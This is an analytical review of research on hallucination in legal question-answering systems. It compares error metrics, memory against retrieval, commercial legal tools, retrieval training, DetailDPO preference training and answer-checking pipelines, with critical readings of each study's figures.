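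An LLM judge that does well on students' work may do worse on text written by models. In *BenGER* (2026), which uses German case solutions, the judge's assessments of whether the result was correct had a correlation of 0.76 with human reviewers' assessments for solutions written by people, but only 0.62 for those written by language models. The judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average, but this is weak evidence of agreement on any single solution, since the reviewers' own marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

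### Errors per answer, per claim and per citation

Even with a perfect grader, the error rate depends on whether researchers count wrong claims or answers containing at least one wrong claim. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 5 claims has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of containing an error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance, almost five times as high.

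How real systems compare can also depend on whether hallucinations are counted per answer or per claim. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on 149 questions about the GDPR. GPT-5 with keyword search and GPT-4 with embedding search tied, each with at least one hallucinated claim in 20.1% of its answers. But GPT-5's answers averaged 17.9 claims, of which 1.5% were hallucinated, while GPT-4's averaged 6.9, of which 3.0% were. The per-answer rate may matter more to someone who will act on the whole answer.

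These rates include claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. Das and colleagues also give "strict" rates, which count only contradicted claims and so should be no higher than the first rates, but for several systems they are higher. The two sets of figures must therefore come from different comparisons.

The cardiology study shows how much error rates per claim and per answer can differ. If 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong and an answer has about 7.4 accepted claims, roughly 21% of answers contain an error that the verifier accepted. The interval around the 3.2% is wide, so the share of answers could be from 5% to 40%, and it would be lower if errors cluster in a few answers. Even the low end of that range is well above the reported 1.7%.

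The way errors cluster can change the rate of faulty answers by a factor of ten, even when the rate of false claims stays the same. If 100 answers contain ten claims each, and 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, then 20% of the answers are faulty when each false claim is in a different answer, but only 2% are faulty when two answers contain all the false claims. Converting a rate per claim into a rate per answer therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed across answers.

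The error rate per claim also depends on how the grader divides the text into claims. "You are exempt if you register by 31 January and do not sell alcohol" could be one claim or two. If the date is wrong, the error rate is 100% with one claim and 50% with two.

Error rates calculated per citation leave out any statement that has no citation. If the grader checks only whether the cited sources exist, an answer that gives the wrong turnover limit but cites the real section 12 has an error rate of 0%, while an answer that gets the whole rule right but cites only a nonexistent section 112 has an error rate of 100%.

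### Why small tests cannot rank similar systems

In the GDPR test, each answer changes a system's hallucination rate by 0.67 percentage points, so the systems with rates of 20.1% and 21.5% differ by only two answers, 30 against 32. The margin of error on each rate is more than six points either way. Researchers would need about 6,500 questions per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 20% and 22%. They would need fewer if every system answered the same questions, because hard questions would then affect all of them.

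With 202 queries, Magesh and colleagues could distinguish a hallucination rate of 17% from one of 33%, but could not have distinguished 17% from 20%. Ovcharov used a bootstrap on 100 Ukrainian questions and likewise found no reliable difference between any two models.

Adding questions to a test reduces the margin of error but does not correct a grader's bias. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, some of them because they were vague. With this judge, a system that wrote vaguer answers would score lower than an equally accurate one, even on a longer test.

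## Answering from memory compared with answering from retrieved text

A model should answer better when it has the text of a rule than when it relies on memory. The size of the improvement depends on how much the model has memorized and how often the search step finds the right text, and both vary widely.

### What models remember

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 1,042 questions. None of the models could search the web or consult documents. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, which had four options each, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 86.9% and GPT-5.4 85.9%. The lowest score was 57.7%, from Cohere's 2024 model Command R. The other 737 questions required a written answer, and GPT-5.4 had the highest average score on them, 0.451 out of 1.

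That score does not mean that GPT-5.4 got more than half of its written answers wrong, though the paper comes close to reading it that way. Three-quarters of the score is an F1 over the separate statements in the model's answer and in an expert's reference answer, and the rest is similarity of meaning. If the reference contains one fact and the model gives that fact plus three other true ones, precision is 0.25, recall is 1.00 and F1 is only 0.40. (Longer answers still scored higher on average, partly because the stronger models write more.)

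A legal expert regraded a sample of 323 answers, with two students checking the citations, and considered 41.8% of them useful to a practising lawyer. An LLM judge had put the figure at 8.8%. The sample covers all 15 models, so the best ones probably did better than 41.8%.

The judge also checked 5,140 citations to numbered provisions. It classed 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real provisions that did not support the statement, and 1.6% as nonexistent. A program that only checks whether a provision exists would have accepted nearly all the bad citations. The human graders and the judge agreed on whether an answer contained a bad citation for 91% of answers. In every disagreement the judge had missed a bad citation, so the true share of correct citations may be a little below 53.2%.

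GPT-5.4 had the highest share of correct citations, at 90.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 49B had the lowest, at 23.1%. GPT-5.4 was also the judge. Relative to the human graders, it was harsher on its own answers than on most others in its general marks, but the paper doesn't report a separate human check of its citations.

Models did worst when a question depended on one exact fact. Of the ten hardest written questions, three asked which judge wrote a ruling and four asked for an article number in a 2022 statute on conciliation. The hardest, with an average score of 0.04, asked who wrote a 2025 ruling that some of the models could not have seen in training. Average scores were 0.24 for questions about the deciding judge, 0.28 for questions about whether a rule exists, and 0.51 for questions about the difference between two legal concepts.

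On the multiple-choice questions, the majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes, but the larger problem is that models make the same mistakes. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

*CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures exact recall more finely, using all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 versions. In one task, the model receives the text of a provision and the date of the version, and has to name the article, paragraph and subparagraph. The best of ten models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. On average, the ten models got both the article and the paragraph right only about a third as often as they got the article right.

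All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may well do better. The scores also understate some models' knowledge. OpenAI's o1 scored lowest, but it often responded that it could not tell instead of attempting an answer.

In the reverse task, the model gets the article number and has to recite the text. DeepSeek-R1 recited Article 45 of the Advertising Law correctly but then added a penalty clause from Article 64. Article 48 of the law on entering and leaving China covers permanent residents, but when asked for it, the model invented a rule about people stranded by natural disasters or equipment failure. A reader without the statute would have no reason to doubt either answer.

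A model can recall the law precisely and still be weaker than others at legal analysis. When the same models analysed 254 cases published by China's Supreme People's Court, Doubao-1.5-Pro came only seventh. Across the ten models, recall of paragraphs correlated at 0.70 with marks for case analysis, but ten models is a small sample, and the prompt included the court's ruling, which made the analysis easier.

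### What goes wrong on the way from question to answer

A model that looks a rule up doesn't have to recall it, but the search can fail in other ways. Suppose the stallholder's question about the market fee goes to a system that holds the past and present regulations of every town in the country and the court decisions about them.

The search has to find a passage about exemptions from the fee, but many passages will merely resemble the question. Lexis+ AI seems to have retrieved such a passage when it attributed a Virginia case to the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. Magesh and colleagues point out that the retrieved order has about 900 words, contains the word "judge" nine times and has a plaintiff called William Luther. Lexis+ AI also confused two doctrines with similar names. When asked about "equity clean-up", which lets a court of equity decide a case's other legal issues, it described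 "clean hands", which bars claimants who have acted in bad faith.

Questions that exclude something cause similar trouble. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system built on 947 documents about AI policy. One test question asked about pilot programmes run by organisations "other than" major governmental bodies. The top three passages retrieved all came from a US presidential executive order, which matched the topic but came from the kind of body the question excluded.

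A search can find the right section of a regulation but return an outdated version. Xu and colleagues tested two chatbots with web search switched on. They asked Doubao-1.5-Pro for Article 11 of China's Administrative Litigation Law as it stood on 27 June 2017, four days before an amendment took effect. The chatbot correctly identified the 2014 revision as the one that applied, but it returned Article 11 of the original 1989 law, which the 2014 revision had renumbered as Article 12. The numbering is so confusing that the paper's own explanation of the right answer contradicts itself.

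DeepSeek-R1 had to find Article 82 of the Securities Law as of August 2014, but it used a web page from December 1998. Its reasoning mentioned the date, but it used the page anyway because two other pages seemed to suggest that the text had not changed. A 2005 revision had moved the old Article 82, on takeover reports, to Article 89. The Article 82 in force in 2014 banned the use of misappropriated public funds to trade securities. Xu and colleagues give only two examples to show how such errors happen, which is too few to estimate how common they are.

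A missing document can have the same effect as an outdated one. Mathur and colleagues also asked which section of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 creates AI research institutes. Their collection did not include that act, so the search returned the acts for earlier years, and the model sometimes presented the contents of those acts as the law for 2026.

A retrieval system can also return documents from the wrong jurisdiction. When Mathur and colleagues asked what role the public sector would play in AI adoption in South Korea, the search returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, because the collection had nothing suitable on South Korea. The model described their contents as South Korean policy. In other such cases, it named the country each document came from, which lets the reader notice the problem.

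A model can misread a document even when it has the right one. Court decisions are easy to misread because they set out each side's arguments before accepting or rejecting them, so many of their sentences don't state the law. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. In another answer, the tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held.

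This difficulty affects automatic graders too. Deußer and colleagues retrieved the right passage in the first ten results for 92% of questions about Australian case law, compared with 77% for the Abu Dhabi financial rulebooks. Yet the entailment model found far more contradictions between answers and passages for the Australian cases, with average scores of 0.40 to 0.68, compared with 0.13 to 0.37 for the rulebooks. Some of these contradictions were not errors, because an accurate summary of a judgment will contradict the arguments the court rejected.

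Finally, a correct answer depends on identifying which source prevails. Westlaw's tool produced the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court cannot do. Lexis+ AI presented the rule in the California case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. Matching passages to questions more closely would not prevent this second mistake. A decision that overrules a rule usually has to discuss it at length, so a search for the rule is likely to find that decision.

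### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

Most of the US examples come from Magesh and colleagues' test of commercial tools in spring 2024. They registered their 202 questions publicly before running them, so they could not pick the ones that the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases and 22 contained a false premise. The first three columns of the table give percentages of all answers. The last is calculated from them and leaves out the incomplete answers, most of which were refusals or had no citations:

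| | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 17 | 18 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 33 | 25 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 17 | 62 | 46 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Lexis+ AI gave a usable answer to most questions, while Ask Practical Law AI gave one to only a fifth. Nearly half of the answers that Ask Practical Law AI gave with a citation were wrong.

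GPT-4, answering from memory, hallucinated more often than any of the three retrieval tools. This supports retrieval, but less strongly than it seems to. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so it had less freedom to decline. Among questions that received a direct answer, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Much of their advantage may therefore have come from answering fewer questions. Westlaw's tool apparently ran on GPT-4, so its results and GPT-4's are the closest the study comes to comparing one model with and without documents.

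Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about a particular jurisdiction or date, but they were also common on ordinary bar exam questions. The tools did best on questions with a false premise. One such question, about the time limit for certain whistleblower claims, relied on law that Congress had since amended. Lexis+ AI corrected the premise and cited the current section.

### The same model with and without documents

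A fairer test of retrieval compares the same model with and without documents. Three of the studies do this, all with small models of about seven billion parameters.

Maharjan and Yadav (2026), in *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, asked Mistral-7B ten questions about policy guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its average faithfulness score was 0.35 from memory and 0.62 with three retrieved passages. But an answer from memory can be true and still score badly on faithfulness. In the paper's example of a hallucination, the model was asked how a city should reframe obesity as a policy problem and replied with a medical definition of obesity. The reply did not answer the question, but the paper accepts the definition as correct.

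Deußer and colleagues ran two models with and without passages from the Abu Dhabi rulebooks. Each model's total RePASs score hardly changed when it had the passages, but the components did. Qwen2.5-7B covered 17% of the obligations in the passages when it answered from memory and 30% when it had the passages. For Teuken-7B, a German model, coverage rose from 25% to 33%. The answers from memory contradicted the rulebooks less, which offset their lower coverage in the total score. Qwen2.5-7B's contradiction score was 0.08 from memory and 0.19 with the passages. Deußer and colleagues explain that an answer that states no specific provision contains little that could contradict the rulebooks.

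Both models gave more of the relevant duties when they had the text, though they still left out most of them. The runs from memory included only 132 questions for one model and 89 for the other, compared with 150 for the runs with passages, but that difference seems too small to explain the rise in coverage.

The smallest gain is in Mathur and colleagues' study. They wrote 300 questions from expert articles on AI policy and scored the answers for accuracy between 0 and 1. They also ran GPT-5.4, without documents or web search:

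| | From memory | With retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.581 | 0.605 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | not tested |

GPT-5.4 answering from memory (0.777) and Mistral-7B answering from retrieved text (0.605) differ in both the model and the documents, so comparing their scores can't show whether a large model's memory is better than retrieval. When both models answer from memory, GPT-5.4 scores 0.196 higher (left-hand column). Retrieval raises Mistral-7B's score by 0.024 (top row), or about seven more correct answers in 300, and with so few questions that gain could easily be due to chance.

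The study therefore shows that switching from a weak model to a much stronger one improved performance far more than adding retrieval to the weak one, but it doesn't show how retrieval would affect GPT-5.4. The effect could be larger than it was for the weak model, because a stronger model may use the documents better and ignore irrelevant ones, or smaller, because it already knows more of the answers.

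The questions also put retrieval at a disadvantage. Some concerned recent policies that were not in the collection, so no search could have found the answers, but GPT-5.4 may have learned about some of these policies in training. The paper does not report how many questions were of this kind. Questions about a firm's own internal rules would favour retrieval instead, since no model could have been trained on them.

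### Better search and better answers

If retrieval helps, a better search should help more. One common improvement is to add a reranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. Ordinary search compares separate embeddings of the two. Reranking a whole collection would be too slow, so Maharjan and Yadav reranked only the ten best passages from the ordinary search and kept the top three.

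They report that reranking raised faithfulness from 0.621 to 0.797, but their scores for the ten individual questions do not support this. Those scores average 0.70 for the reranked version. The basic version's relevance scores, which the paper averages at 0.70, actually come to 0.797, so the two averages have probably changed places. The corrected figures are:

| | From memory | Basic search | Reranked search |
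|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The remaining gain in faithfulness comes from one question about laws on reporting infectious diseases, where the basic search found nothing useful and the answer scored zero. On the other nine questions, both versions average 0.69. Reranking improved three of these answers, made three worse and left three unchanged. Ten questions are far too few to show whether reranking is worthwhile, so they don't support Maharjan and Yadav's conclusion that it is "essential".

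#### Training a search model on rulebooks

Deußer and colleagues tested search itself more thoroughly, on 3,191 questions and 13,705 passages from the Abu Dhabi rulebooks. They noticed that ObliQA's published training and test questions come from overlapping sets of documents, so a search model might be tested on passages it was trained on. They therefore split the questions again by document, which makes their figures not comparable with earlier ones.

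They started from LegalBERT, a small model trained on legal text, and improved it in three stages:

1. Matching claims to evidence. Software turns each question into a statement and hides about 80% of its words. The model learns to fill them in from the passage that answers the question, which teaches it what kind of passage supports what kind of claim.
2. Separating similar passages. The model sees 16 questions at a time with their passages, and learns to place each question's embedding close to its own passage and far from the other 15.
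3. Adding keyword search. The final score is 0.8 times the model's score plus 0.2 times the keyword score, after dividing each by its highest value for that question.

The third stage matters when two rules use nearly the same words. For example, the wrong passage might have a model score of 1.00 and a keyword score of 0.50, while the right one has a model score of 0.95 and a keyword score of 1.00, because it contains the exact rule number in the question. The weighted totals are 0.90 for the wrong passage and 0.96 for the right one, so the right passage moves ahead.

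Recall at 10 is the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first ten results:

| Search method | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|
| LegalBERT as released | 0.256 |
| After stage 1 | 0.495 |
| After stage 2 | 0.732 |
| After stage 3 | 0.774 |
| Keyword search alone | 0.678 |
| E5-large-v2, a general search model | 0.758 |

The rise from 0.256 to 0.774 is large mainly because LegalBERT started so low. It had learned legal vocabulary but had not been trained to search. The gain is about ten points over plain keyword search, which needs no training, and less than two over a general model that anyone can download. Deußer and colleagues also used results on the same questions to choose how long to train, which may have raised their system's score slightly. However, their model is about a third of the size of E5-large-v2, which helps a bank that has to run everything on its own computers.

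The finished system still missed nearly a quarter of the relevant passages. If a missed passage contains an exception, the model that writes the answer never receives it.

#### Changing the search model or the answering model

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, tested whether the search model or the answering model matters more. They used the 100 questions and the passages on Victorian criminal law from which Franzone and colleagues apparently built their benchmark. Three search models and two answering models gave six combinations, and all six answered every question. The table gives the results in per cent:

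| Search model | Found the labelled passage | Correct with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86 | 95 | 93 |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52 | 77 | 76 |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53 | 75 | 73 |

Changing the search model altered average correctness by up to 20 points, while changing the answering model altered it by only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. Even very capable models therefore gave noticeably worse answers when the search was poor. This is a reason to doubt that GPT-5.4 could do without documents on more obscure questions, despite its good result from memory.

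It is less clear how far the finding extends to other systems. Both answering models were among the strongest of their time, which left little room for a difference between them. The choice of answering model would surely have mattered more if one had been a seven-billion-parameter model. The questions also deliberately avoid the wording of the passages, which makes the search unusually hard. Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 Embedder and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have published their data and code, but an independent test would be more convincing.

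GPT-5.2 also judged the answers. An internal review found that 99% of its judgments were accurate. It scored its own answers slightly below Gemini's, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

Butler and Butler sort the errors by cause. They call an answer a hallucination if the retrieved passages do not support it, even if it is correct. If the passages support a wrong answer, the cause is a retrieval error when the labelled passage is missing from them and a reasoning error when it is present. Support is checked first, so an unsupported answer counts as a hallucination even if the search found nothing the model could use.

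They conclude that search failures trigger many of the hallucinations in legal systems. GPT-5.2's results fit this, as the passages supported 97% of its answers with Kanon 2 Embedder, but only 87% with OpenAI's search model and 82% with Google's. However, whether a poor search leads to unsupported statements seems to depend on the model. The passages supported 95% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with Kanon, 96% with OpenAI's search model and 92% with Google's, even though OpenAI's found the labelled passage far less often than Kanon did.

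A missing passage did not always lead to a wrong answer either. OpenAI's search model retrieved the labelled passage for 52 of the 100 questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 correctly when given its results, so at least 25 of the correct answers came without that passage. Only four of Gemini's 100 answers lacked support in the retrieved text, so at least 21 of those 25 had support in other passages. The measure of search accuracy therefore leaves out some useful passages. Butler and Butler did not run either model without documents, so their results do not show how many questions the models could have answered from memory.

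#### A tuned search that did not improve the answers

Mathur and colleagues found no such link between search and answers. They trained their search model, ColBERTv2, on labelled examples from the AI-policy collection and tested it on 50 questions. One measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score given to each question. A question scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second and 1/4 if it is fourth. Training raised this average from 0.642 to 0.748 for the best version of the model.

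The same version's recall at 20 fell from 0.585 to 0.484. Recall at 20 matters more for this system because the answering model receives the first 20 passages. It loses information when a relevant passage drops off that list, but gains none when one moves from third place to first. When the untrained Mistral-7B wrote the answers, accuracy was 0.605 with the original search model and 0.580 with a trained one.

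Part of the fall in recall may come from how the passages were labelled. Mathur and colleagues hand-labelled only the original search model's 50 best results for each question, so the trained model got no credit for finding relevant passages outside that list. They acknowledge that this favours the original model. The rise in mean reciprocal rank is more convincing because the trained model achieved it despite this bias. The fall in accuracy from 0.605 to 0.580 is small for 300 questions, so it is safest to conclude that better ranking did not visibly improve the answers, rather than that it made them worse.

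Mathur and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that stronger retrieval sometimes led to "more confident hallucinations" when the relevant document was missing. They give no count of these hallucinations and did not measure confidence. The claim rests on examples such as the defence act and South Korea, and neither compares the original search model with the trained one. The examples show that a model can misuse related documents when the right one is absent, but they don't show that better search increases this danger.

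If anything, the paper's evidence on training points the other way. For a question about AI policies in Virginia, a trained search model ranked a passage from West Virginia sixth. Mathur and colleagues describe such mix-ups between authorities as a common error that training had helped to reduce.

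## Training methods and answer checking compared

Developers can improve the search so that the model gets better text to work from, train the model to read that text more carefully, or check its answer afterwards. Liu and colleagues, whose DetailBench measures errors in the details of rules, compared several training methods on one small model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Each training example for DPO has a question x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

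L = −E[log σ(βΔ)]

Δ = log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to question x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model made before training. Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. E is the average over all pairs, and β controls how far the model must move from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.

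Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, Δ becomes log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, the loss drops to 0.626. With β fixed, the loss depends only on Δ, so it also falls if both answers become less likely and the rejected one's probability shrinks by a larger factor.

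### One wrong detail per pair

In an ordinary preference pair, the two answers may differ in length, order, wording and several facts, and the model can learn from any of these differences. In LegalRewardBench, for example, length alone was often enough to identify the better answer. DetailDPO, which Liu and colleagues published in April 2026, removes most of these differences by copying a correct answer and changing one detail. For the market-fee rule, the preferred answer might give the limit as €20,000 and the rejected one as €23,000, with every other word the same.

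A program makes the changes by raising or lowering a threshold by 10–20%, swapping a unit without converting the number, replacing "shall" with "should", widening or narrowing the scope, or altering or dropping a condition. The training set has 10,000 pairs, split evenly among these five types of detail.

The theoretical argument concerns the gradient, which is the direction and size of the adjustment that a pair makes to the model. Each token contributes to it, and the contribution depends on where the token is:

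- Before the changed detail, both answers have the same tokens and the same preceding text, so their contributions cancel exactly.
- At the changed detail, the tokens differ. Liu and colleagues assume that each contributes at least some amount δ.
- After it, the tokens match again but the preceding text differs. They assume that each contributes at most a small amount ε.

If n tokens differ and m do not, the unchanged tokens contribute at most mε in total. The changed tokens contribute at least nδ if they all push the model in the same direction, so they dominate when nδ is greater than mε. Liu and colleagues also give a lower bound of √n × δ for changed tokens that push in different directions, but this does not follow from their assumptions, because two equal and opposite contributions would add up to zero.

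On 500 training examples, the average gradient was 3.8 times as large at the changed tokens as elsewhere, compared with 1.1 times for ordinary DPO. This supports the basic idea but falls short of the condition in the proof. Liu and colleagues estimate that 1–5% of tokens are detail tokens. Even at 5%, there are 19 unchanged tokens for each changed one, so the proof would require a ratio above 19. With a ratio of 3.8, the changed tokens account for only about 17% of the total when the gradient sizes are simply added up, so most of the signal may still fall elsewhere.

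### Eight methods on one model

The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B by Detail Error Rate (DER), the share of details that the model gets wrong, and by how often it judged correctly whether a facility complied with the rules:

| Method | DER | Correct compliance judgments |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 0.28 | 65% |
| RAG, no added training | 0.23 | 70% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.19 | 73% |
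| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.16 | 75% |
| KTO | 0.16 | 76% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.15 | 77% |
| SimPO | 0.14 | 77% |
| DetailDPO | 0.11 | 82% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the main model to earn high scores. KTO and SimPO are related to direct preference optimization (DPO). KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and SimPO corrects for answer length and doesn't need a frozen copy of the model during training.

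DetailDPO's abstract reports a reduction of 42–61%, but those figures compare it with supervised fine-tuning and with no training. The reduction is 27% against ordinary DPO and 21% against SimPO. The trained results varied by about 0.01 between runs, so the order of the four methods that scored between 0.14 and 0.16 could be due to chance, but DetailDPO's lead over them is probably real.

The methods compared with DetailDPO had some disadvantages, though. The supervised version trained only on compliance conclusions, so it had little chance to learn details. Ordinary DPO used randomly generated rejected answers, which are probably much easier to tell from good answers than the rejected answers a developer would normally use. DetailDPO also had an extra training term that rewarded accurate quotations from the source. Its DER was 0.12 without that term and 0.15 without the one-detail pairs,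 so the pairs account for most of the gain.

The RAG version received five passages from a basic keyword search, while every other model in the table received the full documents, so its result is no reason to choose training over retrieval. Liu and colleagues did not try a better search or combine RAG with a trained model. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* that such gaps are common, and that earlier surveys mostly treat remedies separately, with little discussion of how they interact.

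Larger models also benefited from DetailDPO. Qwen2.5-72B's DER fell from 0.14 to 0.06 after about 72 hours of training on eight high-end GPUs. Liu and colleagues suggest that auditors could then concentrate on "flagged edge cases", but DetailDPO does not flag the details it gets wrong. If each of a rule's five details has an independent 6% chance of being wrong, about 27% of rules would contain at least one error. The comparison includes no 2026 model, so the gain on a current frontier model is unknown.

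### How closely the test resembles the training data

No test document appears in the training set, but the same process produced both sets, with the same output format and the same five types of detail. Nearly half of the 322 source documents are synthetic, and two documents from one template could end up in different sets. Liu and colleagues do not report how many test items use synthetic documents.

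Training could also improve the score without making the model read more carefully. DetailBench accepts a scope or condition if it shares enough words with the annotators' phrase, which favours a model that has seen thousands of such phrases. This cannot explain why the error rate for thresholds fell from 0.30 to 0.09, the largest drop of any type, because the number in a threshold has to match exactly.

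The best evidence that the training generalises comes from documents in other fields. Without further training on these documents, DetailDPO lowered the model's DER from 0.26 to 0.15 on financial filings and from 0.24 to 0.14 on clinical guidelines. Ordinary DPO lowered it to 0.18 and 0.17, so most of the improvement did not depend on the one-detail pairs. The paper does not report the size of these two test sets or who marked the correct details.

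None of this addresses answers that leave out a whole rule. The rejected answers include some that omit a condition but none that omit an entire rule, so the model isn't directly trained to avoid that error.

### Pairs with a planted citation error

Ovcharov used the same approach for citations to Ukrainian law, making one pair from each of 2,244 court decisions from 2024. The preferred text in each pair had a correct citation, and the other had a false one. After DPO training, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the correct text higher in 99.7% of validation pairs, averaged over three runs.

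The task may have been very easy, as the model passed 95% accuracy within 30 of its 339 training steps. The two texts in each pair came from a fixed template and differed only in the citation. In about a quarter of the pairs, the false citation had an article number between 9000 and 9999, higher than any in Ukraine's codes, so the model could reject it from the number alone. In another half, the false citation named the wrong code, which the model could possibly tell from the surrounding text.

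A model that solved only those pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 87.5%. The remaining quarter swapped in another article from the same code, and the tested model must have solved nearly all of these too. It may have learned which articles apply, or merely that courts cite some articles far more often than others. Ovcharov does not break the results down by type of error, so we cannot tell which.

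He withdraws the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that such training could replace human oversight. A harder test would use neighbouring articles from the same chapter, or articles repealed before the decision, and have the model write its own answers. DetailDPO did pass a test in which the model wrote its own answers.

### Supplying the right statutes

Giving a model the right text may reduce its citation errors without further training. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, tested this on 21 essay questions with three models from 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus). Each model answered with the question alone, then with sample answers from other years, and then with both the samples and the relevant statutes, which a legally trained member of the team had picked by hand.

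Among the answers that experts chose to comment on, adding the statutes cut the share with comments about missing or incorrect statutes from 34.3% (11 of 32) to 16.7% (6 of 36). Each group had 63 answers, so these comments affected 17% and 10% of all answers. With so few comments, the difference could be due to chance.

A law graduate's separate check of all 3,016 mentions of laws and precedents in the answers gives stronger evidence. Across the three models, 24% of mentions were false with sample answers alone and 15% with the statutes added. Claude 3 Opus improved most, from 17.6% to 5.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 11.5% to 10.2%.

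The exam marks improved less than the citations. Claude 3 Opus rose from 30.4 to 37.1 out of 100, but the other two models gained about a point each. The share of commented answers criticized for poor application of the law to the facts fell from 31% to 28%. Choosing the statutes is also part of what the exam tests, and an ordinary search would not choose them as well as a lawyer who had consulted sample solutions.

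### Checking and revising an answer

Developers can correct a model's answer without changing the model or its documents. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) describes two popular methods, Chain-of-Verification and RARR. In both, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers those questions and rewrites the draft. If a draft gave the market-fee limit as €30,000, one question would be "What is the turnover limit in section 12?"

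The third step matters most because a model that answers the question from memory may repeat its mistake, whereas checking section 12 would correct it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about self-correction in general, and recommends that tests of revision also report how much of the original answer's supported content survives. Otherwise, a method could score well by deleting anything doubtful.

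#### An editor, a fact-checker and a team of agents

*HalluDetect* compares five versions of a chatbot for Indian consumer law, all running on Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents. Another model played the customer in 30 simulated conversations with each:

| Version | Model calls per reply | Hallucinations per turn | Conversations with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 2 | 0.82 | 60% |
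| Stricter instructions | 2 | 0.77 | 63% |
| Editor revises the whole reply | 3 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Fact-checker tests each claim | 4 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Separate agents for separate tasks | 3 | 0.42 | 47% |

The editor and the fact-checker both started from replies written under the stricter instructions, so 0.77 is the fair baseline for them. The editor cut hallucinations per turn by 42% and the fact-checker by 24%, although the fact-checker needed an extra call. But the fact-checker left fewer conversations with any hallucination, so which did better depends on the measure. In the version with separate agents, one routes the question, another finds documents, a third works out the answer and a fourth drafts any formal letter.

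The differences are small, as the best and worst figures in the last column are 14 and 19 conversations out of 30. An automatic detector counted the hallucinations, and only about 55% of its flags were correct when people checked them. It did not count omissions, so an editor that cut a reply about the market fee to "You may be exempt" would score perfectly.

#### A separate critic

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, compared six systems on 185 items from existing legal benchmarks. All ran on the same open-weight model, Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B, and worked from the same collection of passages. An answer passed the strict test if it reached the right conclusion and every citation pointed to a passage that the system had retrieved. The figures are percentages:

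| System | Right conclusion | Right conclusion and valid citations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 57.3 | 38.4 |
| Fixed format with a self-check list | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Better search | 60.5 | 43.2 |
| Researcher and writer agents | 58.4 | 21.6 |
| Draft, self-review and rewrite | 51.4 | 21.6 |
| GANDR: fixed format with a separate critic | 71.9 | 70.8 |

Self-review did badly. The model often corrupted the passage labels in its citations, for instance by adding a subsection number, and then approved the corrupted labels. GANDR's critic, a second run of the same model, checks each claim in the draft against the cited passage. It receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the reasoning behind the draft.

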